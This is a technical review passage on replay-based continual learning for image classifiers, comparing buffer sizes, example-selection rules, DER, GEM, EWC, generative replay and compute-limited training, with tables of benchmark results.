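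Image classification is the cleanest available test of buffer size because the new data are the same whatever the buffer holds. In reinforcement learning, an agent that forgets a skill also stops collecting good data about it. Image tasks also share one scale, accuracy, and joint training on the whole data set takes little enough compute to serve as an upper reference.

The same features make these tasks a poor model of training on different environments. All the images in a data set have the same format, the network's job is always to name what is in the picture, and the correct answer for an image never changes between tasks. Game-playing and coding environments can differ in all these ways, and the skills needed for them usually take far more data to learn. The number of stored examples that is enough to protect an image task is therefore probably too low for most of these environments.

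Results also depend on whether the network is given the task each image comes from. A network with a separate output layer for each task chooses between two digits, while one with a shared output layer must choose among all ten, including digits that never appeared together in training. In *An Investigation of Replay-based Approaches for Continual Learning* (Bagus and Gepperth, 2021), a network with a shared output layer and no replay ended at 19.9% accuracy on the five MNIST tasks, compared with 98.3% for joint training. The 19.9% is about what a network would score if it classified only the last two digits correctly.

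In *GDumb*, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) criticise both the separate output layers and the neat sequence of tasks. They argue that outside the laboratory, classes can reappear, boundaries between tasks are blurred, and the network isn't told which labels are possible. Training on many environments lies somewhere between the two formats. A game screen or a written prompt usually shows which environment the network is in, but the network often uses the same output weights for all of them.

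### How accuracy changes with buffer size

In 2019, Chaudhry and colleagues found gains of 7% to 17% with a single stored example per class, although most researchers at the time expected a network to memorise such a small buffer and benefit little from it. Plain replay also beat more elaborate methods designed to prevent forgetting.

Accuracy rises steeply with the first few hundred stored examples and then levels off. The table shows average accuracy after five tasks in *Rehearsal Revealed*, which used a shared output layer and split the buffer equally among the tasks seen so far. Mini-ImageNet contains more varied photographs, and its five tasks cover 25 classes in total.

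| Total stored examples | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.9% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| 500 | 87.1% | 65.1% | 39.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 70.7% | 46.6% |

Increasing the buffer from 100 to 500 examples adds 14 to 18 points, and another 500 examples add only three to seven. Harder data sets gain more from the second increase than easier ones, partly because they have fewer stored examples per class. For example, a buffer of 100 holds ten examples of each digit but only four of each Mini-ImageNet class.

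In *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods*, Merlin, Lomonaco and colleagues (2022) looked for the buffer size beyond which extra storage helps less. They tested several replay methods on four benchmarks and concluded that storing about 1% of the training data usually gives reasonable results, though a lot of forgetting can remain even with more storage. For CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, and in the table above another 500 still add nearly six points. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, most of the methods performed poorly at every buffer size they tried.

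Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026), in *Neural Succession*, measured how many stored examples it takes to protect one task from a single later one. They used the five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10 and tested all 20 ordered pairs. For each pair, they trained a ResNet-18 on the first task and then on the second, mixing in stored images from the first. They varied the number of stored images from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 25 and gave each task its own output layer.

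Without replay, the forgetting score averaged 0.289. Dipu and colleagues counted a task pair as repaired once forgetting fell below a tenth of the accuracy the network had reached on the first task, so a network that had reached 90% could lose up to nine points. All 20 pairs met this criterion with at most 325 stored examples, and the median was 100. Each task has 10,000 training images, so the median buffer held 1% of the first task's data, in line with the rule of thumb from Merlin and colleagues.

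In the same experiments, networks forgot more when the two tasks were less alike, even though all the images came from one set of photographs. Before training on the second task, Dipu and colleagues froze the network and measured how well a simple classifier could solve that task using the network's existing features. The better the classifier did, the less the network later forgot, with a correlation of −0.79 across the 20 pairs. In a separate test with tasks made up entirely of vehicles or entirely of animals, forgetting averaged 0.17 when both tasks came from the same group and 0.31 when they came from different groups.

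This compatibility score did not predict how many stored examples a pair needed (correlation 0.01). The first 25 examples helped more in pairs that forgot more, but Dipu and colleagues point out that those pairs also had more room to improve. A trainer could use such a score to find the environments most at risk of being forgotten, but not to set the buffer size.

Each pair in this experiment had only one later task, but in a long sequence the same stored examples have to prevent forgetting during many later tasks. So even if each environment needs about 100 examples here, 10,000 may not be enough for 100 environments.

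### Overfitting to the buffer

*Rehearsal Revealed* examines overfitting, in which a network memorises the stored examples but forgets the rest of the old task. Its networks learned five tasks from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, with 50 to 100 stored examples per task and batches of ten new and ten stored images. On Mini-ImageNet, after both the second and fifth tasks, the loss on the first task's stored examples was zero, but the loss on its test images had risen.

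The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. After the first task, the network sits in a valley of low loss for that task. *Rehearsal Revealed* maps a two-dimensional slice of this landscape through three points: the weights after the first task, and the weights after training on the second task with and without replay.

Training with replay has two phases. At the start, the stored examples have almost no loss and so produce almost no gradient. The new images dominate the gradient, and the weights move quickly towards the solution for the new task alone. As the weights climb out of the first task's valley, the loss on the stored examples rises until it balances the loss on the new ones. The weights then follow the edge of the valley towards lower loss on the new task.

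Training therefore ends near the edge of the low-loss region, where the stored examples are the least reliable guide to the first task's loss. The low-loss region computed from the stored examples extends farther than the true one. The final weights have low loss on the stored examples, though that loss rises steeply nearby, and they already have high loss on the first task's test images.

The landscape also explains why replay works despite this. The researchers took 100 pairs of models, from before and after the later training, and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them:

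θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights after the first task and after later training with replay, and α runs from 0 to 1. The loss on the first task rose steadily along the line from θ₁ to θ₂, with no peak in between, so θ₂ was in the same low-loss valley as θ₁ or on its rim. The loss also stayed low along the lines between models trained with different random buffers. Fine-tuning without replay leaves the first task's valley. Replay raised final average accuracy over fine-tuning by 60 points on MNIST and by 9 and 7 points on the two harder data sets.

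Overfitting to the stored examples gets worse over longer task sequences. On CIFAR-10, where the network saw each new image only once, there was little overfitting after the second task, but by the fifth the loss on the first task's stored examples was close to zero. The gradient on the first task's test images grew from the first task to the second and much more by the fifth, which indicates that the weights had moved farther up the slope of that task's loss. Each new task pulls the weights towards the edge of the low-loss region again, and the same stored examples have to counteract it.

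If the weights end up too near the edge, a few extra training steps on the buffer alone should move them inwards. With 100 stored examples, these steps raised accuracy from 72.9% to 82.3% on MNIST and from 25.7% to 29.8% on Mini-ImageNet. With 1,000 examples, the gains shrank to 1.6 and 0.8 points, as one would expect if larger buffers overfit less. On CIFAR-10, the gain was under one point even with 100 examples, within the variation between runs. The gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several numbers of extra steps and reported the best.

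Chaudhry and colleagues concluded that repeated training on a tiny buffer does not harm performance on old tasks, because the new task's data keep the network from relying on the memorised examples alone. Their evidence came from digits rotated by 20, 40 or 60 degrees, where the old and new tasks have a lot in common. *Rehearsal Revealed* accepts that new data can help in this way when tasks are closely related, but argues that unrelated tasks pull the weights towards the edge of the low-loss region. Both papers support replaying a small buffer over no replay, but they differ on how much of the old skill survives. Very different environments resemble unrelated tasks, the less favourable case.

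Zero loss on the buffer is not evidence that a network has kept a skill. To detect forgetting, a trainer needs old examples that are never used for training, and these also take up storage.

### Which examples to store

Choosing stored examples at random is the usual baseline, and balancing them across tasks is the easiest improvement. Merlin and colleagues compared an equal split of the buffer between MNIST tasks with a split that gave each task three times as many slots as the one before. With 100 slots, accuracy was 82.4% for the equal split, 73.6% for the split that favoured recent tasks, and 72.8% for one that favoured the oldest tasks. With 5,000 slots, the equal split led by only about two points. If there are four old tasks and a threefold ratio, the smallest task gets two or three examples in a buffer of 100 and 125 in a buffer of 5,000.

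Complicated selection rules can do worse than random choice if they upset this balance. The well-known rule gradient-based sample selection (GSS) keeps examples whose gradients point in different directions, on the theory that varied examples cover a task better. Bagus and Gepperth compared it with their own simple class-balancing rule, using the same replay method for both. On five MNIST tasks with at most 500 slots, the simple rule reached 93.1% accuracy and GSS 61.2%. They then trained a network on each buffer alone. On CIFAR-10, the GSS buffer gave 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while most of the other buffers gave 21% to 24%.

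Once the classes are balanced, one must still choose between easy and hard examples. *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning* (Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2024) defined an example's learning speed as the share of training epochs (full passes through the data) after which the network classified it correctly. An image that the network gets right from the tenth of 100 epochs onwards has a speed of about 0.9. The study found that networks forgot slowly learned examples first and seldom forgot quickly learned ones. Replay did not change this order, but networks with larger buffers retained examples they had learned more slowly.

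This suggests that buffers waste slots on the easiest examples, which the network will remember anyway, and on the hardest, which a small buffer cannot keep it from forgetting. Hacohen and Tuytelaars therefore proposed Goldilocks, which discards a chosen percentage of the fastest- and slowest-learned examples and picks at random from the rest. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into two tasks, with buffers of 1,000 and 10,000 images (4% and 40% of the first task's data). The table shows average accuracy over both tasks. Herding keeps typical examples, and maximum entropy keeps those about which the network is least certain.

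| Rule | CIFAR-10, 4% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 4% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.7% | 95.0% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Maximum entropy | 84.4% | 94.6% | 64.3% | 77.9% |
| GSS | 85.3% | 95.6% | 64.2% | 80.1% |
| Herding | 88.4% | 94.5% | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Goldilocks | 89.0% | 96.0% | 71.5% | 80.6% |

Typical examples do better than random ones when the buffer is small, and worse when it is large. GSS, which tends to pick examples that the network learned slowly, shows the reverse pattern. Hacohen and Tuytelaars conclude that small buffers should lean towards quickly learned examples, although two of their figure captions state the opposite. Bagus and Gepperth disagree in part, finding that unusual images and images for which the network's predictions were uncertain were also good choices for buffers of 50 to 500 images. They used smaller networks and mostly simpler data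 sets, which may explain the difference.

The gains are small compared with the effect of buffer size. On CIFAR-100 with the small buffer, Goldilocks beats random choice by 2.5 points, while a random buffer ten times larger adds ten points. Choosing a bad rule can hurt more than Goldilocks helps, since three of the rules in the study score nearly five points below random choice in the same test. Goldilocks also has two settings to tune, which random choice does not, and it doesn't work for a stream that the network sees only once, because it needs many passes through the data to measure learning speed.

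However, Hacohen and Tuytelaars found that the same mixtures of easy and hard examples worked well whichever of three tasks came next. They trained networks on one set of CIFAR-100 classes, then on other classes, on recognising how far an image had been rotated, or on images with random labels. If this result holds more widely, a trainer can fill the buffer without knowing which environment will follow.

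The benefit of selecting examples carefully also depends on how training uses the buffer. Some selection rules pick a coreset, a small weighted set of examples whose combined gradient approximates that of the full data. In *Gradient-matching coresets for continual learning* (2021), such a rule beat reservoir sampling by a clear margin when a new network was trained only on the buffer. The margin was smaller in ordinary replay, where the weights also retain much of what the network learned from the full data.

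Another option is to store examples at random and choose carefully which of them to replay at each step. Yang, Feng and Chan (2022), in *A Benchmark and Empirical Analysis for Replay Strategies in Continual Learning*, compared eight ways of choosing them. On MNIST nearly all gave about 87% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they ranged from 34% to 41%, and the best method replayed the examples whose loss would rise most after a trial step on the new data. No method was best on every data set. One based on disagreement between a network's own predictions had the least forgetting on two data sets, but did much worse than the others on a third, which had 121 classes in every task.

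### Training on the buffer alone

Prabhu and colleagues tested how much of the success of these methods comes from the buffer itself. Their method, GDumb, fills the buffer as data arrive but does no continual learning. When someone wants a prediction, it trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone.

GDumb gives each class a quota equal to the number of buffer slots divided by the number of classes seen so far. It stores a new image only if the image's class is below the quota. If the buffer is full, the new image replaces a random one from the class with the most stored images. A buffer of 500 slots holds 250 images of each class after two classes and 50 of each after ten. The rule doesn't require task boundaries to be marked.

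Prabhu and colleagues tested GDumb in ten experimental settings from earlier papers, with the same data, networks and buffer sizes. GDumb matched or beat the best published accuracy in almost all of them, often by a large margin, including in settings that other researchers had designed for their own methods.

A method that beats GDumb must have gained something from the thousands of images it saw and discarded. Many methods did not beat it, so they lost more by training in sequence than they gained from the full stream. The result also shows a weakness in the benchmarks, because a few dozen images are enough to learn a rough version of an image class. A high score may therefore show little more than that the buffer was balanced. GDumb does not retain skills despite its good results, because it trains each new network from scratch.

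*Rehearsal Revealed* offers a reason for GDumb's advantage. The region of weights that works for every task shrinks as tasks accumulate, and a network that starts in the first task's low-loss region has to move from there to the shared one. A newly initialized network can be trained directly to fit all the stored examples.

GDumb's advantage also did not hold in every experiment. Merlin and colleagues found that it did well on MNIST with a large buffer, but poorly on CIFAR-10 and on CORe50, an object data set designed for continual learning. Ordinary replay was the best method on CORe50 at every buffer size. A plausible reason is that Merlin and colleagues trained for 50 to 100 epochs on each task, while several of the settings in which GDumb won allowed only one pass through the stream. Longer training on each task lets a network learn more from data that the buffer later discards.

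GDumb would probably do much worse on skills that take a lot of data to learn. An agent that needed millions of steps to master a game could hardly relearn it from 1,000 stored ones. In that case the buffer can only help the network retain what it has already learned, so preserving the weights matters more than it does on these benchmarks.

### When old tasks come back

In most of these experiments a task never returns once it has ended, which is harsher than many real sequences. Studies of newspaper headlines, email and parents' speech to children have found that the chance of needing information again falls as a power of the time since it last came up, so old items become rare but still recur.

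Gandhi, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Mitigation of Catastrophic Interference*, tested whether this pattern reduces forgetting. They introduced the classes of CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet in 10 or 20 phases. In each phase, new classes had all 500 of their training images, while the number for an older class followed

f(x) = a·x^(−b)

where x grows with the number of phases since the class first appeared, and a and b are constants. With a = 500 and b = 1, a class has 500 images when x is 1, 250 when x is 2 and 50 when x is 10. Gandhi and colleagues compared this schedule with ordinary replay and with an exponential decline, and gave each the same total number of old images over the whole run. The table shows final accuracy over all classes.

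| Old data in training | CIFAR-100, 10 phases | CIFAR-100, 20 phases | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 phases | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| Ordinary replay | 39.9% | 38.6% | 24.2% | 20.7% |
| Exponential decline | 37.3% | 35.9% | 22.2% | 18.3% |
| Power-law decline | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.0% | 27.0% |

Joint training reached 50.5% on CIFAR-100 and 34.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. The power law's lead over ordinary replay grew with the number of phases, from 3.0 to 4.6 points on CIFAR-100 and from 0.8 to 6.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, ordinary replay was slightly better.

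The experiment is weaker evidence about recurring environments than it first appears, because the old images in each phase were a random subset of those from the phase before, so the network never saw a new example of an old class. In effect, Gandhi and colleagues tested a way of dividing stored data among classes that favours recent ones. They also kept a lot of old data, with even the oldest classes retaining about 10% of their images in the main runs. When they cut this minimum to 1%, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 28.9%, and on Tiny-ImageNet the power law did slightly worse than ordinary replay.

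Merlin and colleagues found that favouring recent tasks was harmful, but they gave each task three times as many slots as the one before it, which left the oldest of four tasks with 1/27 as many as the newest. An allocation that follows a power law falls quickly at first and then levels off, so old classes keep a useful minimum. An exponential decline does not level off in this way, and it did worse than ordinary replay in all four tests.

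Actually returning to an environment should help more than this experiment shows, because each return brings new examples and makes the network less likely to memorise a fixed few. That would fit the theoretical result that learners need far less memory when they can pass through a sequence several times.

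## Image-classification experiments on getting more from a small buffer

Choosing better examples adds a few points of accuracy at best, so researchers have also looked for ways to get more out of what the buffer holds. Most of these methods use extra memory or computation, which a count of stored examples doesn't measure.

### Storing the network's old outputs

An image classifier computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Ordinary replay stores each image with its correct label. Dark Experience Replay (DER), which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, stores the image with the logits that the network gave it at the time, and penalises later changes in them:

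L = L_new + α · mean of ‖z − h(x)‖²

Here x is a stored image, z its stored logits, h(x) the network's current logits for x, and α the strength of the penalty. This is distillation with an earlier version of the network as the teacher. The trainer doesn't need a copy of the old network because the buffer already contains its logits.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the network once gave a photograph of a cat the logits (4, 3, −2), which correspond to probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.2%. After training on other tasks, it gives the same photograph the logits (4, −1, −2). The probability of "cat" is now 99%, so ordinary replay has almost no error to correct. But the network has lost the information that this cat looks rather like a dog, information that probably helps it classify other cats and dogs. The squared distance between the two sets of logits is 16, so DER pushes the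 dog score back up.

DER uses the same training loop as ordinary replay with reservoir sampling, but saves the logits from the current step along with each new image, so it doesn't need marked boundaries between tasks. The first images of a new task get their logits from a network that has not yet learned the new classes, so the stored scores may favour the wrong answer. A variant, DER++, also stores the label and adds β times the ordinary loss on stored examples. Setting both α and β to 0.5 gave stable results.

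Ten 32-bit logits take up 40 bytes, which adds about 1% to the 3,072 bytes of a CIFAR-10 image. The extra memory grows with the number of possible outputs. A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens would need 400 KB for every position in a stored text, unless the trainer kept only the highest logits.

Buzzega and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in five tasks and on Tiny-ImageNet in ten. The table shows final accuracy with a shared output layer.

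| Stored images | CIFAR-10, ordinary replay | CIFAR-10, DER | CIFAR-10, DER++ | Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary replay | Tiny-ImageNet, DER | Tiny-ImageNet, DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.8% | 61.9% | 64.9% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| 500 | 57.7% | 70.5% | 72.7% | 10.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| 5,120 | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 27.4% | 36.7% | 39.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DER++ with 200 stored images beats ordinary replay with 500. With the same buffer size for both, its lead falls from 20 points at 200 images to under three at 5,120. On Tiny-ImageNet the lead grows with the buffer, probably because 200 slots hold about one image for each of the 200 classes, which is too few for any of the methods to work well.

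DER++'s lead over ordinary replay also depends on the test and the length of training. With a separate output layer for each CIFAR-10 task, the two methods were within a point of each other at every buffer size. The networks in the table trained for 50 epochs on each CIFAR-10 task and 100 on each Tiny-ImageNet task. When the network saw each CIFAR-10 image only once, the lead with a 200-image buffer was four points instead of 20.

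Two further measurements suggest why stored logits help. Buzzega and colleagues added random noise to the final weights and found that the loss rose less for networks trained with DER than for those trained with ordinary replay. Ordinary replay on a tiny buffer tends to leave the weights near the steep edge of the low-loss region, and DER may leave them farther from it. They also trained new networks on the buffers alone. DER's buffer gave higher accuracy than one with labels only, especially when the buffers were small, so some of the gain comes from the extra information the logits carry about each image.

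### Using the buffer only to correct the gradient

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) corrects any training step that conflicts with its stored examples, but never trains on them. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) argued that training directly on the stored examples would overfit them. They also objected to distillation because it holds the network to its old answers, which prevents later tasks from improving earlier skills. GEM allows this improvement because it lets the loss on old tasks fall.

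GEM computes a separate gradient for each earlier task at every step, and correcting a step requires solving a small optimisation problem with one variable per earlier task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100 with a network of about 1.1 million weights. By the last task, the 19 old gradients would take up about 84 MB in 32-bit numbers, while the largest buffer tested, 5,120 images, takes up about 16 MB.

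Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate gradients with a single one, g_ref, which the trainer computes on a random batch from the whole buffer. If its dot product with the new gradient g is negative, the trainer uses this instead of g:

g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] g_ref

Suppose g = (1, 0) and g_ref = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, and the dot product of g_ref with itself is 2, so

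g̃ = (1, 0) + ½ (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

The dot product of g̃ with g_ref is zero, so a small step leaves the loss on the buffer unchanged. The loss on the new task still falls, but only half as fast, since g̃ · g is 0.5 and g · g is 1.

Averaging the old gradients can hide damage to one task. Suppose two earlier tasks have gradients (−1, 1) and (2, 0), which average to (0.5, 0.5). The dot product of this average with g is 0.5, so A-GEM leaves the step unchanged even though it raises the loss on the first task. GEM would change the step to (0.5, 0.5). GEM better protects the worst-affected task, while A-GEM may do better on average because a single old task can't block a step that helps the others. Chaudhry and colleagues accept this trade-off. With a hundred very different environments, though, an average could hide the complete loss of one.

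In the CIFAR-100 test, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored images to 65.4% with 5,120. The network saw each image once and had a separate output layer for each task. GEM did much worse when Buzzega and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a shared output layer. It reached 25.5% with 200 images and 25.3% with 5,120, while ordinary replay rose from 44.8% to 82.5%. A shortage of examples can't have been GEM's main problem on CIFAR-10, because storing more images didn't help it.

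A plausible explanation is that GEM stops the old loss from rising but doesn't bring it back down. In the two-weight model from the earlier sections, GEM can't correct the first step on environment B, which takes the weights to (0.8, 1). Every later step keeps their sum at 1.8, so training ends at (0, 1.8) and the output in A never returns to 2. Ordinary replay continues to (0, 2). In a network with a shared output layer, the first steps on new classes can do far more damage because they lower the scores of all the old classes at once.

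### Protecting weights instead of storing data

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) doesn't use stored examples at all. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed it because replay needs a store that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. When training moves from task A to task B, EWC minimises

L = L_B + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

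Here L_B is the loss on task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of task A, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that mattered more. In a control experiment that penalized changes to all weights equally, the network kept much of its performance on task A but could not learn task B properly.

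The importance comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the network's predictions respond to each weight. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

Fᵢ = average over the data of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

At the end of a task, the trainer runs the task's data through the network and computes Fᵢ for each weight by averaging the squared derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to that weight. If a weight has almost no effect on the predictions, its Fᵢ is close to zero, and training on the next task can change the weight freely.

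Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the EWC penalty from Bayes' rule. A probability distribution over the weights contains all the information about them from task A's data, and EWC approximates this distribution with a bell curve that has a separate width for each weight. Sanati and colleagues prove that a learner with the exact distribution wouldn't forget, so how much EWC forgets depends on how rough its approximation is.

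The two-weight model shows what it leaves out. After training on A, both weights are 1 and equally important. With λF/2 set to 1 for each, EWC minimises

w₁² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at (0.5, 1), so the output in A is 1.5 instead of 2, and the output in B is 0.5 instead of 0. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it can't represent that a rise in one makes up for a fall in the other. An exact penalty would need an importance value for every pair of weights. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, that would be about 120 trillion values. *Continual Learning* (2020), a work on replay methods, explains that the approximation reduces this to one value per weight.

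Even with its approximation, EWC has to store each weight's old value and importance, which takes about 88 MB for a ResNet-18. Nearly 29,000 CIFAR-10 images would fit in the same memory.

Buzzega and colleagues compared the methods in the three standard versions of the problem, which van de Ven and colleagues describe. The class-incremental test uses one output layer for all tasks, while the task-incremental test uses a separate one for each task. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same while the inputs change. An example is the permuted-digits test, where each of 20 tasks scrambles the pixels of the MNIST images in a different way. The table shows final accuracy, and the methods that use a buffer store 500 images. Online EWC is a variant of EWC that keeps one running penalty for all earlier tasks.

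| Method | CIFAR-10, class-incremental | CIFAR-10, task-incremental | Permuted digits, domain-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| Online EWC | 19.5% | 68.3% | 75.8% |
| A-GEM | 22.7% | 89.5% | 67.6% |
| GEM | 26.2% | 92.2% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary replay | 57.7% | 93.6% | 80.6% |
| DER++ | 72.7% | 93.9% | 88.2% |
| Joint training | 92.2% | 98.3% | 94.3% |

Online EWC does well on permuted digits, beating ordinary replay with 200 images (72.4%), but in the class-incremental test it is no better than training without protection. Suppose the first task contains planes and cars, and the second contains birds and cats. After the first task, the network can tell planes from cars, and EWC protects the weights it uses to do so. But neither task requires the network to tell a plane from a bird, so EWC has no such skill to protect. During the second task, "plane"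 and "car" are also wrong answers for every image, so training lowers their scores for all inputs.

A single stored photograph of a plane counteracts both problems, because it gives the network an example where "plane" is right and "bird" is wrong. A stronger penalty can't provide that comparison. Buzzega and colleagues suggest that EWC also performs poorly because importance values from an early task become unreliable once later tasks have moved the weights.

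### Generating old images

Another way to avoid storing images is to train a second network to imitate them. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017) uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces images resembling those of earlier tasks, and the old classifier labels them. A new classifier and a new generator then train on these images mixed with the new task's real data. This is a form of Robins's pseudorehearsal that uses realistic images instead of random patterns.

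The generator takes up the same amount of memory however many tasks there are. A generator with three million 32-bit weights needs 12 MB, as much as about 3,900 CIFAR-10 images. The generator can also produce new images at every step, so the classifier has no small fixed set to memorise. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* proposes this method for situations where privacy prevents a trainer from keeping the original data.

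The generator must itself learn one task after another, and it learns about old tasks only from the previous generator's output, so its mistakes accumulate. If each new task removed 5% of the generator's remaining variety, about 60% would remain after ten tasks and less than 1% after a hundred. Good generators are also hard to train on complex images, and producing images adds computation to every step. A language model has an advantage because it is already a generator and can write its own replay text.

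### Combining a buffer with weight protection

Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan (2026), in *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation*, use a buffer to decide which weights may change. Their method keeps a slow model, which accumulates skills, and trains fast copies of it on new tasks with any existing method, such as DER. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Take the next two tasks and train one copy of the slow model on them in each possible order.
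2. Keep the copy with the higher accuracy.
3. Use the buffer and the new tasks' data to estimate the gradient g and the curvature H of the loss at the slow model's weights.
4. Move the slow model's weights w part of the way towards the copy's weights w_fast:

w_new = w + (H + λI)⁻¹ [λ(w_fast − w) − g]

Here I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ moves the slow model closer to the copy. Along a direction with curvature h and zero gradient, the slow model moves a fraction λ/(h + λ) of the distance to the copy. With λ = 1, it moves the full distance where the loss is flat, but only a tenth of it where the curvature is 9.

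In the two-weight model, the slow model is at (1, 1) and the copy, after training on B, is at (0, 1). With the full curvature matrix for A and λ = 1, the update gives (0.4, 1.4). The second weight rises to make up for the first, even though the copy never changed it, and the output in A is 1.8. The full matrix is far too large for a real network, so Nag and colleagues use simpler approximations, mainly one curvature value per weight, as in EWC. With that approximation, the update gives about (0.67, 1) and an output in A of 1.67.

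The experiments used five two-class tasks from MNIST with 50 stored images, and ten tasks from CIFAR-100 with 500. On MNIST, adding the method to DER raised accuracy from 86.5% to 95.1% and reduced mean forgetting from 35 to 10 points. Ordinary replay improved from 89.3% to 92.0%. On CIFAR-100, a version with a third, even slower model raised DER from 40.6% to 45.2% and ordinary replay from 38.0% to 43.5%. Results also depended less on task order. Over all 120 orders of the MNIST tasks, the standard deviation of DER's accuracy fell from 4.9 to 1.8 points.

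The advantage was largest with 30 to 100 stored MNIST images and shrank as the buffer grew and replay came closer to joint training. On CIFAR-100, 50 images were too few for stable results with any method, and the advantage had again narrowed by 1,000 images. This fits the idea that weight protection mainly makes up for gaps in the buffer.

The comparison favours the new method, however. To try both orders, the trainer needs the full data of two tasks at once, which on MNIST is about 24,000 images, while the buffer held only 50. Ordinary replay did not get the same access. The new method also took 122 seconds per MNIST sequence, compared with 28 seconds for the replay method it was built on, so some of the gain could come from extra training. The tests were also easier than class-incremental ones because Nag and colleagues renumbered the labels within each task, so on MNIST the network only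 had to classify each digit as the first or second of its pair.

### Whether memory or computation is scarce

Quadrupling the training time to make up for a few hundred missing images makes sense only if memory is scarcer than computation. Most research has assumed it is. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, examined 77 papers from four recent machine-learning conferences and found that all but three limited how much data was stored, while more than half didn't mention how much computation was needed.

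*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) kept every past image and limited the number of training steps instead of storage, arguing that storage costs almost nothing compared with training. At two cents per gigabyte per month, the 33 GB of ImageNet-1K, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, costs 66 cents a month to store. The paper puts the cost of a typical continual-learning run on the same data at about $500. At the same storage price, a billion video game frames, at 84 × 84 greyscale pixels each, would cost about $140 a month to store.

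The network, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet-1K, received 1.2 million images from 1,000 new classes in 20 instalments of 60,000, either one group of classes at a time or in random order. After each instalment it could train for 400 steps on batches of 1,500 images. Those steps processed 600,000 images, equal to about half of the stored images at the start and a quarter at the end. In a third test, the network received 580,000 photographs of landmarks in the order people had uploaded them, with 100 steps per instalment. Methods that needed extra computation got fewer steps, so that every method used roughly the same total computation.

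None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat simple replay, which drew stored images at random with equal shares for each class and trained on their labels:

- Ignoring the class balance made little difference in most tests, but cost 2.5 points when the new classes arrived in random order.
- Training only on the newest images erased the original ImageNet classes completely.
- A rule that selected varied images by clustering got only half as many steps, because it first had to run candidate images through the network, and it did clearly worse than random choice.
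- Corrections to the final layer, which aim to remove its bias towards recent classes, sometimes helped early on, but simple replay caught up.

Distillation also did worse. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 20 instalments for one of the best distillation losses, the squared distance between logits that DER also uses.

| Test | Simple replay | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| New classes in random order | 55.9% | 54.9% |
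| New classes in groups | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Landmarks | 35.7% | 26.4% |

The final gap on landmarks was 11.4 points with 40 steps per instalment and 3.9 points with 400, so distillation does worst when computation is most limited. This is consistent with DER++'s much smaller lead after a single pass through CIFAR-10.

The small gaps in the first two rows are less conclusive than they look. Prabhu and colleagues gave distillation 267 training steps instead of 400 to offset the compute used by running a teacher network on every image. But in the compute budget for their clustering rule, they counted such a run as a third of a training step, which would have allowed distillation 300 steps. DER doesn't need these teacher runs, because its buffer already holds the old logits. The results are therefore stronger evidence against distillation with a separate teacher than against DER. Neither issue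 is likely to explain the nine-point gap on landmarks.

Pretraining changed what a small budget could achieve. Prabhu and colleagues tried training only the network's last layer, which takes little enough compute to allow three times as many steps. Final accuracy on landmarks was 24 points below full training, but the gap was only nine points for a network pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs. Training only the last layer of that network also beat full training of the weaker network by eight points on average.

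A limit on computation has some of the same effects as a limit on the buffer. If a tenth of all training goes to old data from 100 environments, each environment receives a thousandth of the total, however much data the trainer has stored. Trainers with large servers are usually limited by computation. Verwimp and colleagues observe that past data are generally available when training happens on the original server, and they agree that the amount of computation deserves more attention. They also describe cases where memory is limited.

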